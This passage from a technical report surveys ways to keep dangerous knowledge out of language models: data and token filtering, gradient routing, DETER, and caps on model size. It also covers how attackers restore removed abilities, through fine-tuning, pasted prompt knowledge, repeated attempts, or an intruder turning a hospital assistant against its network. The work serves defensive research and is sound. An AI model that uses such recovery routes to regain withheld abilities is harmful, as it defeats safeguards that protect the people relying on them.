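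O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter used the list alone and discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, which contained more scientific text. Their weak filter was the same except in the final phase, where using the classifier as well kept some documents that the list alone would have removed, and the share discarded fell to 5%. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

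The filtered models did badly on WMDP's biology questions, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still showed substantial resistance to fine-tuning on text about biological threats after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

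This is strong evidence that filtering can work at a practical scale. However, the unfiltered model scored only 50% on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, so there was limited knowledge to keep out. Filtering by a list of terms may also work better for biology than for exploit code, because a word such as "pathogen" identifies the subject fairly clearly, while much of the vocabulary of exploits also appears in ordinary programming manuals.

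Developers of genomic models, which train on DNA sequences instead of text, have used filtering too. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on sequences from such viruses and reported that it gained some of the ability its developers had meant to withhold. A model with general ability in genomics may need little further training to gain the specific abilities that filtering was meant to keep out.

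### Filtering single tokens

Unwanted knowledge often appears in only a few words of a harmless document. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from phrases quoted in some of the English pages it was trained on. A document filter has to either discard the whole page or keep the phrase.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the decision separately for each token. They tried to keep out medicine while preserving biology, as a stand-in for dangerous subjects that small models can't learn well enough to test. (The hospital would want the reverse, but the method is the same for any subject.) In their simpler version, called loss masking, the loss becomes

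L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of tokens that count. Take the sentence "The ferry company cancelled two sailings after an outbreak of norovirus." The model reads all of it, but training never rewards the model for predicting "norovirus". In the stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces the word, so the model never sees it.

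Labelling billions of tokens requires a classifier that uses little compute and takes account of context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in one of Google's Gemma models and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated one, to catch whole phrases. They then used these labels to train a small classifier built on two language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards.

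Token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical ability, and its effect grew with model size. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at subjects outside biology.

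The researchers also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest size, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as those treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Models trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and those trained with document filtering only 1.5 times. The document filtering result is far weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced precision and recall, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much. The two groups also measured recovery differently, which matters a great deal.

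A model that lacks a skill should still politely decline requests for it, and token filtering also helped with this. After some training to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

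Labelling errors are the main weakness of filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Discarding more text compensated for a poor classifier, but made the model somewhat worse at every other subject. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

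### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Developers can also train on the unwanted text but control where the network stores what it learns from it. The detachable experts in FlexOlmo did this, but someone had to sort the training data by source. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that works with incomplete labels. The whole network still helps to predict every token, but when the training program calculates the weight adjustments, it blocks or weakens those that unwanted text would cause outside a chosen region. After training, the developer deletes that region.

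The region also tends to learn from unlabelled material that resembles the labelled examples. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single internal dimension. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had labelled. They call this effect absorption. Once the region has learned something that helps predict text on a subject, it also helps with unlabelled text on that subject, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

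Researchers tested deletion on a tiny model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its ability to predict stories about trees and forests. When all the stories were labeled correctly, filtering was best at keeping retraining from restoring that ability. When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing did better than filtering, because the unlabeled stories passed through the filter into ordinary training. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

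Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called it Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | During prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network runs | Only the deletable weights |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | The deletable weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Everything else | The whole network runs | All weights |

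Practising on wanted text without the deletable weights prepares the network for losing them.

The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish left unlabelled, and then tried to remove its Spanish. The remaining weights had learned only about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let all 144 million tokens through. Leakage from the unlabelled text shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

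A harder test used English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and a model with 254 million weights. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where stray biology was most likely to appear. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on biology. In the table, a penalty of 38% means that the unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

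| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on the finished model | 13 million | not given | not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

(The general penalties for filtering are negative because those models spent the saved computation on more general text.)

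These figures allow a rough calculation of r, which most studies of unlearning don't provide. With either filtered model as the oracle, r is about 0.15 for RMU and about 1 for SGTM. By the definition used here, RMU had suppressed biology, while SGTM had removed it by deleting the chosen weights. Neither filtered model is a perfect oracle, because the weak filter left some biology in and the strict one took out much else. The SGTM model was also slightly worse in general at the start, but when the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general quality, it still recovered biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one.

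For a hospital, the loss of knowledge in related subjects is the more troubling result. Medicine is one of those subjects, so strictly filtering out biology would remove much of what the assistant needs to know. SGTM preserved more of this knowledge than the strict filter but less than the weak one.

### Suppressing a subject while training continues

Filtering leaves the discarded text unused. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put it to work as a negative example. They removed the most medical 20% of an educational web collection and pretrained on the rest. At every fiftieth step, they also took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of what they had removed. In simplified form, the two updates are

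θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; retained text), at every step

θ ← θ + cη ∇L(θ; medical text), at every fiftieth step

where c sets the strength of the suppression and was 3 in the largest model. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training resumes after every ascent step and repairs much of the damage to other subjects.

Like Rathi and Radford, they tested recovery by fine-tuning each model on papers from PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature. They measured how much text the model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table shows the results for models with 1.03 billion weights. The last two columns give the change in loss compared with the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, where lower is better.

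| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to document filtering | General text | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

The model in the RMU row was pretrained on data already filtered to remove medical documents, so the row doesn't show how well RMU works on a model trained on unfiltered data.

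DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at 1,030 million. Applying gradient ascent during pretraining, rather than afterward, seems to be essential. At 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished, filtered model, using the same medical documents and an added term to protect general ability. Recovery then required only 1.06 times as much text as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they spread the ascent through pretraining. They don't know why, but initial damage can't be the whole explanation, because RMU also sharply raised the loss on PubMed text and fine-tuning reversed that almost at once.

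Teaching medicine to the suppressed model took 20 times the resources needed for the filtered model, so r is well above 1. At least by this measure, the suppressed model was harder to teach than a model that had read very little medicine. The definition of removal doesn't account for this because it assumes that an attacker would never face a model harder to teach than an untaught one.

The absolute cost is still tiny. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight:

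1,030 million × 20 = 20.6 billion pretraining tokens

2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the attacker needed about 51 steps against DETER and two or three against document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also note that these budgets are small, and claim only to have made the capability harder to recover. They pretrained each model only once and used a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one.

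### When text loss and exam questions disagree

Two or three training steps can't have taught the filtered model medicine. The unfiltered model had read about a billion tokens from the most medical documents alone, which made up 5% of the original collection. The filtered model matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss after a ten-thousandth as many tokens.

One likely reason is that the unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, while the attacker trained on PubMed papers, the very kind of text in the test. Part of the loss on a medical paper comes from its phrasing, abbreviations and layout, and a model can pick these up quickly. Suppose that 95% of a paper's tokens are ordinary words and 5% carry medical facts (the figures are invented):

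| | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on medical facts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.525 |
| Filtered model after fine-tuning | 2.40 | 4.90 | 2.525 |

The averages are identical, but the unfiltered model gives a typical medical fact a probability of about 5%, while the fine-tuned model gives it less than 1%. Fine-tuning made the second model better at the style of medical papers, which offsets its worse predictions of medical facts.

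Glarou and Jaggi's own measurements show a gap of this kind. In the three smaller sizes, they stopped fine-tuning as soon as a model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text, then measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. These are the results at 521 million weights, as extra loss per answer token compared with the unfiltered model:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss has recovered |
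|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The document-filtered model had "recovered" on PubMed but had not improved on the questions. Its extra loss of 1.54 means it still gave a typical token of a correct answer less than a quarter of the probability that the unfiltered model did.

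The methods also rank differently when they are tested on medical questions instead of PubMed text. On PubMed text, DETER resisted the attack nine times as long as token filtering at the largest model size. When the researchers continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, DETER still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, as intended, but by the end it did about as well as the token-filtered model. A developer who wanted to keep out medical expertise, rather than the ability to predict medical prose, would have much less reason to prefer DETER to token filtering.

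This difference in measurement helps explain why document filtering looks durable in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested models on expert questions, and fragile here. The models also differed in size and subject, so measurement can't account for the whole contrast between 300 million tokens and 0.10 million. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the attacker used the same kind of Wikipedia articles that the unfiltered model was trained on, so there was less new style to learn. Recovery took 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of the biology text in the collection.

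Exam scores can also understate progress towards recovery, because small models score near chance on hard multiple-choice questions even while they are learning. Glarou and Jaggi therefore used the loss on correct answers. This loss falls when the probability of a correct answer rises from 1% to 4%, a change that would leave most exam scores the same.

### Starting from someone else's finished model

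The hospital's firm can't use any of these methods directly because it downloads a model that someone else has already trained. It can't filter text the model was trained on, and late gradient ascent achieved almost nothing in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison. Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining did work, but the firm would still have to pay for the remaining 40% of the run.

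The firm can choose its starting model more carefully. Rathi and Radford note that most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models. But those models lack knowledge of biological threats rather than exploits, and their developers did not train them to compete with the best models of their size. The firm would also need to see the filter's design and error rates before relying on someone else's claim that a model lacks knowledge of a subject.

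A developer could make this easier by offering two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users, and SGTM can produce both from one training run. A hospital could take the version without exploit code, provided the developer had chosen that subject before training began. However, with the settings that removed biology best, the complete version was also poor at biology, and an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computation. Looser settings reduced that figure to 30%, but they also removed biology somewhat less well than filtering did. An ordinary model could have matched the version with biology deleted using 88% less computation.

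A firm that distils a general model into a new network can also filter the distillation text, but the general model may still pass on some related information. Filtering the hospital's own fine-tuning data takes less work and is worth doing, although it only keeps the model from learning new unwanted material and doesn't remove what it has already learned.

Even a well-filtered starting model might not meet the hospital's bound on retraining. If each example is 1,000 tokens, the contract's 5,000 examples of exploit code total 5 million tokens. That is more than twice what it took to bring the DETER model back to the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text, but only a sixtieth of what O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. Which result is the better guide depends on how quickly a model that can already program learns to write a working exploit, and neither group measured that.

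## Small size as a limit on capability

The methods so far try to control what a model knows, but a simpler idea is to limit how much it can know by keeping it small. Anyone with the model's file can check its size by counting its weights, also called parameters. The argument is that if dangerous knowledge takes up a lot of room, a small enough model can't hold it, however its developer trained it. The hospital's firm might offer an assistant with one billion weights and claim that its medical knowledge leaves no room for knowledge of exploits.

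### The strict bound

A file of k bits can take 2ᵏ different forms, so it can't distinguish between more than 2ᵏ possibilities. A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, therefore holds at most N × b bits of information. For one billion weights at 16 bits each, that is

1,000,000,000 × 16 = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes (GB)

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) uses the same multiplication to estimate the total number of bits that represent a model. No training method can get around this limit, but it covers only the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a developer could write facts into the model's design, so the model would need no trained weights to hold them. An inspector would therefore have to look at the program that runs the model as well as the weights.

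### Measured capacity

Trained models store much less than the strict bound allows. To measure how much they store, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of invented people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. Random choices make the information easy to count. An employer picked from a list of 263 carries log₂ 263, or about 8 bits, and one person's details come to about 47.6 bits. If a model gives the right employer a probability of one half, it is still missing log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so it has stored about 7. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits stored, including what the models had learned about the names, and divided the total by the number of weights.

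"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" describes GPT-2-type models, with 1 million to 500 million weights, trained on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Converting the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but converting them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

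In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits in each string minus the number needed to encode it with the model's help. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight for weights stored at 16 bits and 3.83 at 32 bits, so doubling the file size increased capacity by only 9%. The largest network in these measurements had 6.9 million weights, so a figure for one billion is an extrapolation.

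*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per weight, so the answer depends considerably on the set-up. These are the results for a model with one billion weights:

| Basis | Bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bound, 16-bit weights | 16 | 2,000 MB |
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | about 3.6 | 450 MB |
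| Facts presented 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 MB |
| Facts presented 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 MB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 100 MB |

At 2 bits per weight, this model could hold the details of about 40 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with seven billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

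### What a storage limit leaves open

These figures limit how much a model can store in total, but a small model may still contain any particular piece of knowledge. A 20-page technical guide takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, so 250 MB would hold more than 4,000 of them. Even Mini-Enedina, the beam-analysis model with 37.5 million weights, would have room for about 150. Its lack of information about exploits is due to its training data much more than its size.

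A specialist model can also use its capacity better than a general one. When only one token in eight of Allen-Zhu and Li's training text carried useful facts, and each fact appeared 100 times in training, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the filler. With 1,000 appearances, they stored only 1.3 times less. A small model trained on clean text about a single dangerous subject could therefore hold far more knowledge of that subject than an ordinary model of the same size.

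The bound is weakest for skills that consist of a procedure. A table of the products of every pair of six-digit numbers has 810 billion entries of about 40 bits each, which comes to roughly 4,000 GB, or 2,000 times what our billion-weight model could hold. Yet the rules of long multiplication fit on a page and give every answer in the table. Morris and colleagues make a similar distinction between memorising a sum and being able to add. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full, then began to replace that material with reusable patterns. So a small model trained on a great deal of text keeps learning after it runs out of room.

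### More capability from the same number of weights

The scores that a model of a given size can reach have risen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this by training six reference models, with 5 million to 800 million weights, and estimating from them how test scores rise with size. They then defined

density = effective size ÷ actual size

where a model's effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need to match its score. If a model with 2 billion weights scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion would, its density is 3.

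The highest density among 29 open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months, as measured on five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched Mistral-7B, from the previous September, with 35% as many weights. A later analysis of 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. Xiao and colleagues found that pruning and distillation usually lowered density, so shrinking existing models doesn't explain the trend.

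There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the tests and the reference models, and their method extrapolates from reference models that all have fewer than one billion weights. Developers may also have trained newer models on material that resembles the tests. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found such contamination in OLMo 3 and concluded that gains on benchmarks are partly shallow, though not illusory. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, an online critique, calls the densing-law paper "very suspect" but leaves the reasons for a later post.

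The general direction is better supported. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated how scores change from month to month when size is held fixed, using developers' published results for open-weight models:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 points |
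| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year with no increase in model size. Across tests, scores rose fastest where the most reasoning was needed and hardly changed for factual recall.

Similarly, in the Medmarks results, Qwen3 4B Thinking did slightly better than Gemma 3 27B, which has almost seven times as many weights. A hospital that ruled out the larger model as too capable would have had no grounds for accepting the smaller one.

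### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

On some reasoning puzzles, networks with a few million weights have beaten models with hundreds of billions. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, an improvement on the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has two layers and, in its main version, up to 7 million weights. The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

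| Model | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Network that answers directly | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (the paper's figure) | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Grok 4 was already well ahead of the Tiny Recursive Model in 2025, and newer general models have gone further. But DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than the Tiny Recursive Model, despite having almost 100,000 times as many weights. A version of the tiny model with 5 million weights solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus, while DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none.

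The tiny network makes up for its size by using the same weights again and again. It works with the puzzle, its current answer, and a set of internal notes. In each round it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. Three rounds make one improvement step, and it takes 16 steps for each puzzle. Since every update passes through the same two layers, the puzzle goes through the equivalent of

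2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers

Jolicoeur-Martineau tried different amounts of repetition on the Sudokus. The network solved 63.2% with the equivalent of 7 layers per step, 81.9% with 20, and 87.4% with 42. Further repetition lowered the score slightly. Each setting also applied during training, so the gain doesn't come purely from extra computation at run time. A larger network, with four layers and fewer repetitions, solved only 79.5%, probably because it overfitted the 1,000 training puzzles.

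It isn't certain which kind of repetition matters most. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, analysed the older Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that the repeated improvement steps raised the model's score from 19% to 39%, while the loops inside each step added only about three points.

These networks can do very little else. They don't read or write language, and they give one fixed answer to each input, so they can't handle a task with many acceptable answers. Developers have to train a separate network on correct solutions for each kind of puzzle. The design that did best on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes. For ARC-AGI, the network also learned a separate code for every puzzle, so a new puzzle would probably require more training. The comparison with large models is lopsided because nobody had trained those models specifically on 1,000 Sudokus, each reshuffled 1,000 times.

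A network like this couldn't write an exploit, which is a long piece of code with many possible correct versions. That limitation comes from the kind of network and its training, and a limit on the number of weights wouldn't enforce it. A few million weights can be enough for a task with a fixed format and a good supply of correct answers.

### Longer reasoning in place of more weights

Language models can reuse their weights too, by writing out their reasoning before they answer. A standard model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so its size fixes the work it does per token but not the work it does per question:

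| Model | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 10,000 | 20 trillion |
| 100 billion weights | 100 | 20 trillion |

Given as much computation as a large model, a small model may be able to break a hard problem into steps it can manage, though its answers won't necessarily be as good. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that this can fail because one wrong token may spoil the answer and the written reasoning may be mistaken. A common remedy is to generate several answers and keep the most frequent one, or the one a scoring program rates highest. Snell and colleagues, whom Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, argued in 2024 that well-chosen computation at run time can help more than extra weights.

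Repeated attempts are most useful to someone who can check the results. Suppose a small model produces a working exploit in only 1% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An attacker can run each program and discard the ones that fail. A larger model that is ten times better would need only about 30 attempts, so its advantage for this attacker is that it saves time and electricity. But if the small model never succeeds, more attempts won't help.

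Longer reasoning helps much less with factual recall. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a reasoning mode on obscure factual questions. Reasoning improved the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 percentage points. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure, presumably because reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact it stored only weakly but can't recover one it never stored.

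### What small models still don't know

The best argument for small size as a safeguard is that broad knowledge of the world takes up space in a model's weights. Nobody can work out the year a particular bridge opened from general principles, so a model must either store that fact or guess. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions of this kind, at seven levels of obscurity, and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. On that scale, the average gain from reasoning was equal to the gain from adding only about 40% more weights.

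Newer models were no better at these questions than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated gain at fixed size was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li claims this falsifies the densing law. A more careful reading, from the online critique, is that open-weight models of a given size aren't improving on Li's questions. Xiao and colleagues mostly measured other abilities, so their trend and Li's can both be real.

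Li's method may exaggerate the importance of size. To sort the questions by difficulty, Li used six models, from small to very large, and discarded any question that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of the questions and tilted the remaining set toward those on which larger models do better. Refusals also affect the scores, since a model that declines to answer loses points on questions it might have answered correctly. But developers' own results on SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, show the same lack of progress at fixed size, although for only ten models.

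At the hospital, a small assistant will therefore probably know less than a large one about rare diseases and the flaws in obscure software. Not knowing about those flaws provides some protection against an intruder who wants to attack an unusual system, but this protection is easy to get around. A small model lacks such facts mainly because ordinary training text seldom mentions them, and an attacker can repeat them 1,000 times in fine-tuning or supply them in the prompt.

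### A cap on the number of weights

A rule exempting every model with fewer than one billion weights from safety testing would be easy to apply to anyone who hands over the model file. For a mixture-of-experts model, the regulator should count all the weights, not only those that run for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost little storage capacity compared with an ordinary model of the same total size, though it used only 8.8% of its weights at a time. Li's results also follow total size more closely than active size.

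The rule would be much harder to enforce on a model that people can reach only through a company's website. Li proposes estimating a hidden model's size from the obscure facts it knows, but the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion weights, and the revised version lowers that to 4.7 trillion.

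How long the cap stayed effective would depend on what the regulator wanted it to limit. It would continue to work well as a limit on stored facts, because Li's estimate of 0.13 points a month is equivalent to only about 25% more weights a year, and the true figure may be zero. Its limit on reasoning would weaken much faster if density kept doubling every 3.5 months, because a model at the cap would then match today's 11-billion-weight models after one year and today's 116-billion-weight models after two. Its owner could also run the model for as long as they liked, because the cap limits weights, not computation.

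The regulator could lower the cap at the same rate to keep up. After two years the cap would be about 9 million weights, close to the size of the Tiny Recursive Model. The trend must end before then for any model that has to write clinical letters, because vocabulary and grammar also take up weights. Nobody knows how small such a model can be, so the regulator would still have to test what small models can do.

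The hospital's contract has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its retraining-cost bound allows an attacker to use 5 million tokens of exploit code, which is about 20 MB of plain text. An assistant with one billion weights and a capacity of 250 MB could memorise all of it word for word and still have more than nine-tenths of that capacity left for medicine.

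## Capabilities regained through context, reasoning and tools

The limits discussed so far apply to a model's weights. A working assistant also uses text it receives while it runs: the user's prompt, documents that other software adds, and the results of any tools it can call. This text can restore a capability missing from the weights without retraining.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

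*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning is an incomplete way to control what a model can do, because a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. The model can then use that knowledge through in-context learning, its ability to pick up a new task from its prompt.

A user can restore a concept that was removed from a model by defining it in terms of concepts the model still has. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows what cats are, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can then restore the concept in one sentence by defining a tiger as a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the simpler concepts too, and the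 model would no longer recognise zebras.

The argument applies even to an oracle model, which was never taught the knowledge in the first place, and no unlearning method can remove knowledge more completely than that. A ratio r of 1 therefore gives no protection against a prompt that contains the missing knowledge. But Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and few dangerous subjects can be explained in one sentence.

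O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models trained without text about biological threats could use biology information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so they could use facts that filtering had kept out of their weights. Since the questions were designed to be trivial with the abstract, the result doesn't show that the models could do anything more demanding with the information.

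The researchers then added circuit breaking, which trains a model to change its internal activations on dangerous text but keep them the same on harmless text. This made the models less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. However, when circuit breaking was the only safeguard, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning on biothreat text when the models were then given the abstract along with the questions.

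The bound in the hospital's contract applies to any prompt, including such prompts, which makes it even harder to meet. A 20-page technical guide is about 15,000 tokens, and many current models accept much longer prompts. If the clause is taken literally, the assistant violates it by repeating, on request, a working exploit that someone pasted into the prompt. The firm would have to count only exploits that go beyond what the prompt supplied.

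O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if harmful information is easy to find through search, a person could find it without the model. This is reassuring when a person is asking the questions, but less so when an intruder has turned the assistant against the hospital's network, because the assistant could find information and act on it without anyone reading it.

### Working out a removed fact

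A model may also be able to infer a missing fact from others it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter are siblings, but may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Deep unlearning aims to remove the target fact and break the chains of facts from which it could be inferred.

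Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. Search. Starting from Ron, it asks the model for related facts and follows the people and things mentioned until it reaches Ginny. It also decodes the model's internal activations to find names missing from the written answers.
2. Select. Another language model checks whether each chain really implies the target fact. DUMIC then keeps the chains whose facts the original model knows with enough confidence.
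3. Sever. It chooses the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every remaining chain, and unlearns those facts along with the target.

Suppose the model holds these four facts (the confidence figures are invented):

| Parent | Confidence that Ron is their child | Confidence that Ginny is their child |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Molly | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each parent provides one chain. Removing the two facts about Ginny breaks both chains with the smallest estimated loss, 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40. These numbers are confidence values, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of how much the model loses when it forgets a fact.

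A chain is only as strong as its weakest fact, so they score the damage to a chain P as

s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) ÷ C_before(P)

where C(P) is the lowest confidence in the chain. If the model gets any fact in the chain wrong, the score is 1. If Arthur's chain fell from 0.80 to 0.20, for example, it would score 0.75.

The researchers tried to remove 100 Harry Potter facts from each of two open-weight models. The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods they used, negative preference optimisation (NPO) with a retain term. The last two columns show the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same and the score on a set of reasoning tasks.

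| Model | What they unlearned | Damage to chains | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
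| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Removing only the targets left many chains usable, especially in Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts broke nearly every chain but also changed most of Gemma's answers about nearby facts. DUMIC's selection was a compromise between the two. With the other four methods, removing only the targets did more damage to Qwen's chains, with scores of about 0.8.

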